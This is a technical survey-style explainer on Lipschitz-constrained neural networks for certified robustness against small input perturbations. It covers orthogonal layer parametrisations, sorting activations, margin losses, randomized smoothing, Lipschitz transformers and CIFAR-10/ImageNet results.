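We can bound a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it after training. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, because the layers' constants multiply. Adding a bias vector doesn't change distances, and ReLU and most other activations are 1-Lipschitz, so it is enough to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1. Choosing 1 doesn't restrict the classifier, because rescaling all scores changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii.

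### Why orthogonal matrices keep the bound tight

Limiting the spectral norms doesn't by itself make the product bound tight, even without activations. If one layer of a two-dimensional network shrinks only the first coordinate to a tenth and the next shrinks only the second to a tenth, the product of their spectral norms is 1, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 0.1.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose and I the identity matrix. Then ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖², so Q preserves every length, and a chain of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. This restriction does not always limit the functions a network can represent. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its score has a gradient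 of length 1 almost everywhere, we can replace each matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The norm is the Frobenius norm, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with the step size and β both equal to 1/2, replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). The step changes each singular value s of W to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, 0.87 after two, 0.975 after three and 0.999 after four.

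During training, however, each update for the classification loss moves the matrix away from orthogonality again, with time for only a few corrective steps between updates. The matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so their spectral norms can exceed 1. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product is about 1.49, so a certificate can't use a constant of 1.

### A map from free parameters to admissible weights

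A second approach uses ordinary gradient descent to train an unrestricted matrix θ. The layer's weight matrix is W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed map whose output always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The software has to compute Φ and differentiate through it in every layer at every training step, but after training it can usually compute W once and store it.

Anil and colleagues use the iteration from the previous section as such a map. They run two or three rounds per evaluation during training and 15 or more at the end to make the constraint tight.

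Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides the matrix by its spectral norm:

Φ(θ) = θ / ‖θ‖₂

Dividing a weight matrix W by its spectral norm, estimated with power iteration, takes little computation. But power iteration can underestimate the norm, which leaves the norm of the rescaled matrix slightly above 1. The division also scales all singular values by the same factor, so values of 5 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.1, and the rescaled matrix may be far from orthogonal.

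To obtain an exactly orthogonal matrix, we can start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential is

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, let θ have the rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the transpose gives A with the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Squaring A gives −0.25 · I, so the even terms of the series add up to cos(0.5) times the identity, and the odd terms put −sin(0.5) and sin(0.5) in the other two places. The result has the rows

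(0.878, −0.479)
(0.479, 0.878)

which is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If we stop the series after A²/2, the rows are (0.875, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.875). This matrix stretches every vector by 0.8%, so cutting the series short breaks the constraint slightly.

The Cayley transform avoids the infinite series but requires a matrix inverse:

Φ(θ) = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For the same A, it gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees in the other direction.

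Almost-orthogonal layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, divide each column i of θ by the square root of Dᵢ, the sum of the absolute values in row i of G = θᵀθ. In matrix form, W = θD^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix with entries Dᵢ. Computing W requires neither a series nor the inverse of a full matrix. Since 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ², we have ‖θx‖² = Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σᵢ Dᵢxᵢ² = ‖D^(1/2)x‖². Substituting x = D^(−1/2)v gives ‖Wv‖ ≤ ‖v‖, so W is 1-Lipschitz.

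If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the row sums of θᵀθ are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.41, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 but it is not orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that such layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

Convolutional layers are harder to constrain. They apply a small set of shared weights, the kernel, at every position of the image, so the matrix for the whole operation is huge. A Fourier transform splits this matrix into many small ones, one per spatial frequency, and we can apply the Cayley transform to each. Every layer then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training. Singla and Feizi instead apply the exponential series directly to the convolution, but their layer has to recompute the truncated series for every new image.

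### An optimizer that stays on the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the update rule so that they remain orthogonal. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary step W − ηG, with learning rate η, generally destroys orthogonality. The modified step keeps only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG:

S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), W ← W · exp(−ηS)

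The product of exp(−ηS) and W is orthogonal because both factors are. In two dimensions, each step rotates W by a small angle without stretching it.

The exponential is slow to compute exactly, but Hu and colleagues point out that the first few terms of its power series approximate it well when the learning rate is small. If the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05, they keep only the terms up to the square. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this approximation stretches vectors by at most about 0.00002%, compared with 0.8% in the example above. They keep more terms for larger norms and compute the exponential exactly when the norm is 1 or more.

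Small errors still accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix, found by setting all singular values to 1 in the singular value decomposition of W. An update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications. On eight H100 processors, a version with one billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. BRONet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million weights and Fourier transforms in its layers, took 10.5 minutes.

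Part of this speed comes from training with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that the constant's validity then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline, as well as on the program that computes the certificates.

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a similar update rule that acts directly on convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore removed the convolutions. Their network holds a vector of numbers, called channels, at each image position. It multiplies these vectors by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies by another orthogonal matrix. The shifts don't change the length of the vector formed by all positions together. Without them, positions can't exchange information until the end of the network. Removing them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

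Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. If a single-channel convolution wraps around at the image borders, preserves all distances, and has a kernel that is small compared with the image, then the kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. For a kernel with two entries a and b, an image with a single bright pixel requires a² + b² = 1, and a uniform image requires (a + b)² = 1, so ab = 0. The size condition is necessary because on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances.

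### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a score by working backwards through the network, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix and setting the entries for inactive ReLU units to zero. In a 1-Lipschitz network, none of these steps can lengthen the gradient. For the score to have slope 1 at an input, every step must therefore preserve the gradient's length there. A ReLU layer does so only if the entries it sets to zero were already zero.

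The function |x| has slope −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0, so a network whose layers each have Lipschitz constant at most 1 can compute it only if no layer shrinks the gradient. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with input weights wᵢ and output weights vᵢ. When x passes the point where unit i switches on or off, the slope of the output changes by vᵢ|wᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most ‖v‖ · ‖w‖, which is at most 1 if both weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at 0, so the steepest symmetric V shape such a network can compute is |x|/2.

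More layers improve the approximation but never give the exact function. Anil and colleagues consider networks of any depth whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, and whose activation is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each entry separately and never decreases. They prove that if the score of such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, the score must be a single affine function.

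They also tested how much this matters in practice, using pairs of probability distributions for which the largest possible difference in mean output, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, is exactly 1. A cone with slope 1 achieves this difference. With 128 input variables, a ReLU network trained to maximise the difference reached 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. With 512 variables, a seven-layer network reached only 0.49.

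When networks were trained on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the largest slope observed in the ReLU network was only about 8. Tighter limits also forced more units to stay on for most images, and in the worst case about 10% were on for every training image. A unit that is always on loses no gradient, but it only performs an affine operation.

### Sorting activations and residual layers

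Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with an activation called GroupSort, which divides the entries of a vector into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into the larger number followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges entries, so it preserves the length of the gradient. Now |x| is easy to compute:

- Multiply x by the column (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x, −x)/√2.
- Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
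- Multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2, which gives |x|.

Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. In the cone experiment with 128 variables and three layers, sorting pairs reached 0.87, and sorting the whole vector reached 1.00.

The network of Hu and colleagues instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries. This lets the network do much the same things as sorting pairs would, because we can sort a pair by rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating it back.

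Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. They use a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions to have two properties. First, the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family. Second, for any two points x and y and any two values that differ by at most ‖x − y‖, some member must take these values at the two points.

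To approximate a function f with an error below ε, we fix a point x and, for each point y, choose a member of the family that agrees with f at both x and y. Near y, this member is above f − ε. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the domain, so the maximum of the corresponding members is above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x. We do this for every x. Each maximum is below f + ε near its x, so the minimum of finitely many of them is within ε of f everywhere. Sorting computes these maxima and minima.

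The theorem covers l2 distances between inputs, but after the first layer it limits the sum of absolute weights in each row, not the spectral norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether the same result holds when every matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Their construction stacks the matrices of two networks, which can raise the spectral norm from 1 to as much as √2.

ReLU can also work if we change the layer around it. A residual layer adds its input to its output, so that it computes x + F(x). If F is 1-Lipschitz, this sum can have a constant of 2, and the bound doubles with every layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use a layer from earlier work that subtracts a special kind of term:

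x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²

To see why this is 1-Lipschitz, let the input change by h. The inputs of the units change by v = Wh, and their outputs change by some z. For each unit, z(v − z) ≥ 0, the same inequality that LipSDP uses, so v·z ≥ ‖z‖². The squared length of the layer's output change is

‖h − τWᵀz‖² = ‖h‖² − 2τ v·z + τ²‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ ‖h‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖₂²)‖z‖²

which is at most ‖h‖² for the permitted values of τ. With a single input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|.

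Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers, with enough width and depth, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set, and can represent the piecewise affine ones exactly. In this first theorem the initial affine map has no norm limit, so we can't determine the network's Lipschitz constant from its layers. In a second theorem, they solve this problem by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and the width can be fixed.

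A classifier with more than two classes has several outputs. If we measure output changes in l-infinity distance, we can treat each output separately, and Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to this case when input changes are also measured in l-infinity distance. For l2, Murari and colleagues state an extension of their first result, but Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. All these theorems are about what some network can compute, and they do not guarantee that training will find that network.

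### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certified radii if its margins are tiny, so the training loss has to reward large margins. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a correct prediction has a certified radius of at least ε when M ≥ √2·ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, √2·ε − M)

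For ε = 0.5, the target is 0.707. An image with M = 0.8 has zero loss, and one with M = 0.3 has a loss of 0.407.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Tsuzuku and colleagues adapted it to Lipschitz training, and Prach and Lampert extended this version. They subtract an offset m from the correct class's score, divide all scores by a temperature t, and multiply the resulting loss by t. With two classes, the loss is

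t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t))

A typical offset m is √2·ε, the margin needed for the desired radius. As the temperature t approaches 0, the loss approaches the hinge loss. At higher temperatures, training keeps enlarging margins beyond the target. For example, with an offset of m = 0.7 and a margin of M = 1.4, the loss is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 but 0.40 at t = 1. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy more.

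GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "no certified answer". This class's score is the second-highest original score plus √2·Lε. If the top two original scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L = 1, the extra class scores 2.907 at ε = 0.5, so the top class wins and the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.6, the extra class scores 3.049 and the model abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the enlarged list of classes, which favours answers that are both correct and certified. A later loss called EMMA adapts the offset to each image's closest rival class, instead of requiring the same margin against all classes.

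If a model correctly classifies two images of different classes at distance 1 from each other, their certified radii can't add up to more than 1. A loss that keeps rewarding an already large margin on one image may therefore reduce the margin on another. The logit-annealing loss, which Lai and colleagues introduced with BRONet in 2025, weakens the reward for images whose margins comfortably exceed the target, so that training focuses on the others.

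### Averaging a classifier over Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz function without any constraint on the weights. Let f(x) be 1 if a classifier assigns x to class A, and 0 otherwise. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x and let p(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns the noisy input to class A. p changes smoothly even at the classifier's decision boundary, where f jumps from 0 to 1.

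Let Ψ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function; for example, Ψ(1.28) is about 0.9. Its inverse Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For every classifier, Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of x under the l2 distance.

To prove this, take a direction u of length 1 and a vector Z of independent standard normal numbers. The slope of p in direction u is the average of f(x + σZ) · (Z·u), divided by σ. Because f lies between 0 and 1 and has average p(x), the slope is largest if f is 1 exactly where Z·u is largest. The average of f(x + σZ) · (Z·u) then equals the height of the normal bell curve at Ψ⁻¹(p(x)). The slope of Ψ⁻¹ at p(x) is 1 divided by this height, so by the chain rule the slope of Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) in direction u is at most 1/σ. A classifier with a flat boundary reaches this limit.

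Now let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise. Each transformed probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, which outputs the class the original classifier is most likely to predict under noise.

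We can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so we classify many noisy copies of the input and use the share of votes for A to find a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as A, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993. With p_B at most 0.007 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.23. Using 10,000 copies takes ten times the computation and, even if all are classified as A, increases the radius only to 1.60.

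Hu and colleagues write that smoothing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations of the network, so most published tests cover no more than 1,000 images. But smoothing works with any classifier, including the transformers behind modern language models, which are much harder to make Lipschitz.

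### Attention and transformers

A transformer represents a text or image as a sequence of vectors, one per token. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, up to multiplication by trained matrices. In standard dot-product attention, the weights are a softmax of the dot products between the token's vector and all the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded.

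Their argument is easy to follow when each token is a single number. Suppose the tokens are t, R and −R. The first output is a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to exp(t²), exp(tR) and exp(−tR). At t = 0 all weights are equal and the output is 0. If R = 10, changing t to 0.1 moves the output to about 5.8. If R = 100, the same change moves it to almost 100, because nearly all the weight goes to the second token. The slope at t = 0 is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3, or (2R² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as R increases.

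If the inputs stay within a bounded region, the constant is finite. In the example, the slope at t = 0 is 67 for R = 10 but 1 for R = 1. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as unimportant in practice, since the set of possible inputs is finite. A finite set of inputs is enough to show that a constant exists, but a useful certificate needs a small one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reports that the known bounds grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

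Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product in self-attention with the negative squared distance between the two transformed vectors, and using the same matrix to transform both. This version is Lipschitz for all inputs, but the bound on its l2 Lipschitz constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. For one layer with 1,024 tokens and attention heads of width 64, the bound is about 75 times a product of weight norms.

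Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1). Real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the slope finite but very large.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalization and trained transformers with limits on all weight matrices throughout. They divided the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d. This makes the main attention step 1-Lipschitz as long as the token vectors stay within a fixed size. They also replaced the residual sum x + block(x) with a weighted average, which for N layers is

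((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

If each block is 1-Lipschitz, the average is too. If the weight limits are looser and each block has a constant of 100, each layer in a 12-layer network multiplies the bound by 9.25, and all twelve together multiply it by about 4 × 10¹¹.

Their smallest models had two million weights and learned to predict text by Shakespeare. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of held-out tokens correctly, and had a lower loss than a public baseline, which may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much worse for models with 145 million weights trained on internet text:

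| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Tight weight limits | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser weight limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest weight limits, four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful for certification. Newhouse and colleagues observed a maximum internal value of 160 in that model, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the true constant may be far smaller. Even the bound of 10 applies to changes in the token vectors, measured by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token, so it does not directly give the number of permitted edits to a text.

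The choice of optimizer also affects a network's Lipschitz bound. Updates from the Muon optimizer have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Weight decay with strength λ first shrinks each weight matrix by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so a matrix of spectral norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − ηλ) + η after the update. If the norm starts at or below 1/λ, it never exceeds 1/λ. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%. The one trained with Muon and an additional cap on the singular values had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with a standard optimizer had a bound of 7,619.

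*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies such caps over all layers to bound how fast the margin can change. This product can still be very large. With λ = 0.1, each matrix can have a norm of up to 10, so the product over eight layers can reach 10⁸.

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Hu and colleagues' network borrows some design ideas from transformers, such as adding positional information to the input, but has no attention layers.

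## How robust are these networks, and what does it cost in accuracy?

As of October 2026, LipNeXt seems to have the highest published certified robust accuracy of any Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues introduced the network, which is built from orthogonal matrices and shifts, earlier that year. A version with 512 million weights, trained partly on computer-generated images, classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly. Its certified robust accuracy is 81.7% at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

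### What these radii cover

CIFAR-10 stores each of an image's 3,072 values as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change to one value is 1/255. An l2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps in a single value, or of one step in each of 36² = 1,296 values. A change of one step in every value has an l2 size of √3072/255, or about 55/255, so it falls outside that radius but within 72/255. A radius of 108/255 almost covers two steps in every value. A person would hardly notice any of these changes, yet for 11% of the test images, LipNeXt classifies the original correctly but there is no guarantee that its answer stays the same under every change within 36/255.

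A change of the same radius, spread evenly over a larger image, alters each value even less. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 36/255 moves each one by less than a tenth of a step. Even a radius of 1 moves each value by only two thirds of a step.

### Progress since 2021

Hu and colleagues collected the results of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. LiResNet in the table below is a residual network from the same research group, and the other names appeared in the previous section. All figures are percentages of the test images.

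| Network | Year | Generated images | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 2021 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layers | 2022 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 2026 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
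| BRONet | 2025 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | 2026 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks that don't use generated images, the score at 36/255 rose by about 12 percentage points in five years. The almost-orthogonal layers of 2022 still have the highest score in this group at 108/255, but they have the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table.

Most of the improvement up to 2025 came from more data, larger networks and better training methods, and only a small part came from better layers. Lai and colleagues, who developed BRONet, also trained older types of layer with generated images. Cayley layers then reached 77.7% at 36/255, compared with 61.4% in 2021, and all seven types they tried scored between 76.4% and 78.3%.

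Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified robust accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the network becomes robust on the training images but no more robust on new ones. With generated images, doubling the size again raised certified accuracy at every radius, though by less than one point at 108/255.

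The scores are much lower on data sets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the largest LipNeXt classified 63.6% of the test images correctly and certified 55.2% at 36/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a version with two billion weights classified 57.0% correctly and certified 41.2%. BRONet had already certified 40.7% on ImageNet with 86 million weights, but it was trained with generated images. LipNeXt didn't use them, and certified only half a point more with 23 times as many weights.

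Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for a radius of 1. It classified 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The earlier LiResNet had certified 14.2% at this radius. In tests on 400 of the classes, making the network four times as wide raised the certified share from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth to 128 layers made no difference.

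### How adversarial training compares

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, so researchers measure robustness by attacking the network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 model for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 came from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. The model classified 93.7% of the images correctly without an attack and 73.7% under attack.

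We can't compare this 73.7% directly with LipNeXt's 81.7%. An l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.65/255, a twelfth of what the leaderboard allows. Changing every input value by 8/255 gives an l2 change of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. The adversarially trained model withstood known attacks that made far larger changes, but a better attack could still lower its score.

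The leaderboard includes one such correction. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an adversarially trained network after training, appeared to raise the score to 75.3% under AutoAttack. A different attack then reduced it to 73.1%, slightly below the leading model. Similarly, in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, MeanSparse fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, just below the leading model's 42.7%.

A closer comparison uses l2 for both methods. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) reported a CIFAR-10 model that classified 84.9% of the images correctly under attacks of l2 size up to 128/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. The 29-point gap may arise because LipNeXt is less robust, because its certificate misses some images on which the network is robust, or because the attacks on the other model missed some adversarial examples.

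Chiron and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by attacking both kinds of network. After adversarial training, a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, correctly classified 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 61.9% under AutoAttack at an l2 distance of 0.5. Their most robust Lipschitz network of similar design reached 76.9% and 53.0%. At this scale, the Lipschitz constraint reduced both ordinary accuracy and measured robustness, but it provided certificates that adversarial training can't.

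Improving adversarial training further also takes a lot of computation. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From a curve fitted to their results, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, but the result gives little reason to expect that computing power alone will solve the problem.

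### How randomized smoothing compares

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks both certify l2 radii, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names them as the leading approaches for this distance. Smoothing is well ahead for large radii on ImageNet. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined two existing networks in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. This method certified about 71% of the ImageNet images they tested at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%.

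Smoothing certificates, however, hold only with high probability, and tests of them usually cover only a sample of the images. Carlini and colleagues also used a classifier trained on many more images than the ImageNet training set contains, so part of the difference comes from the data.

Some newer methods certify robustness with less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as approximately linear near the input, so a formula can replace much of the random sampling. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. If standard smoothing needs 10,000 evaluations of the network, a tenfold speedup still leaves computation equivalent to 1,000 evaluations.

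### What more training data buys

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set, using the same total computation for each. Each doubling of the number of images raised certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less. After long training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolution greatly improves ordinary accuracy.

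Prach and Lampert offer a simple explanation for gains that depend on how many times the training set doubles. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on its k nearest training images. When we add the n-th training image, the chance that it is among the k nearest is k/n. The expected number of additions that affect the prediction is then about k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of n. If each of these additions improves the prediction equally, every doubling of the training set brings the same gain.

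The gain from each doubling must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened. Generated images have also raised accuracy less than the rule would predict. Adding one million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 amounts to 4.4 doublings, which should add about 22 points. When Hu and colleagues added a generated set of about this size, the certified robust accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt rose by 6 points at 36/255 (from 73.2% to 79.2%) and by 11.6 points at 108/255 (from 43.3% to 54.9%). Prach and Lampert suspect that generated images are of lower quality than real ones, and they also found that a network of fixed size gains less and less as more of them are added.

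They also estimated how many training images it would take to solve the problem with more data alone. The distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image shrinks very slowly as the training set grows, at roughly the rate expected for data with 28 independent directions of variation. For the typical distance to fall to about 1, the training set would need more than 10³¹ images.

### The Lipschitz constant as a training setting

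Rescaling a finished network never changes its certified radii, but the Lipschitz constant matters during training because the cross-entropy loss depends on the absolute size of the margins. With two classes, an L-Lipschitz network can give an image at a distance of 0.1 from the decision boundary a margin of at most √2 · L · 0.1. With L = 1 this is 0.14, which corresponds to a softmax probability of only 54%. The loss stays high, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from images that the network already classifies correctly. With L = 32, the margin can reach 4.5 and the probability 99%, so the images the network still gets wrong can have more influence on training. Dividing the scores by a temperature inside the loss has the same effect as dividing L by that temperature.

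Chiron and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training networks with different fixed limits. They also tested LiST, their method for choosing the limit automatically. The table uses two different distances, so its last two columns bound different quantities.

| Lipschitz limit | No attack | AutoAttack, l2 distance 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
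| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Raising the limit L above 4 increases ordinary accuracy but reduces robustness. The network with L = 1 is worse than the network with L = 4 in every column, so a tighter limit can also reduce robustness by preventing the network from learning the task. With L = 128, almost no images are certified, although a third withstand attacks at more than three times the certified distance.

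After each pass through the training data, LiST uses temperature scaling on held-out images to find the best temperature T, then divides the limit L by T. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it if the network is underconfident. L always settled near 35 when started at values between 0.01 and 10. Rescaling a finished 1-Lipschitz network to match its accuracy required a factor of only 1.85, so the limit and the network have to adapt to each other.

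With L near 35 and no offset, the network's probabilities differed from its accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, but its certified robust accuracy was little more than half that of the network with L = 4. Good calibration is useful, but someone who expects attacks has no obvious reason to prefer that balance. LiST can shift the balance with an offset in the loss, as in the last row, while keeping the probabilities accurate to within 1.2 points. The final L also depends on the amount of data, and it settled at 5.2 with 1,000 training images instead of 50,000.

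### Arguments that accuracy must fall

Some loss of accuracy under attack is unavoidable if the classes touch. Suppose the input is a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and its class is its sign. A classifier can be right every time without an attacker, but an attacker who can move the input by up to 0.1 can push any number within 0.1 of zero across the boundary. These numbers make up 10% of inputs, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90% at that radius.

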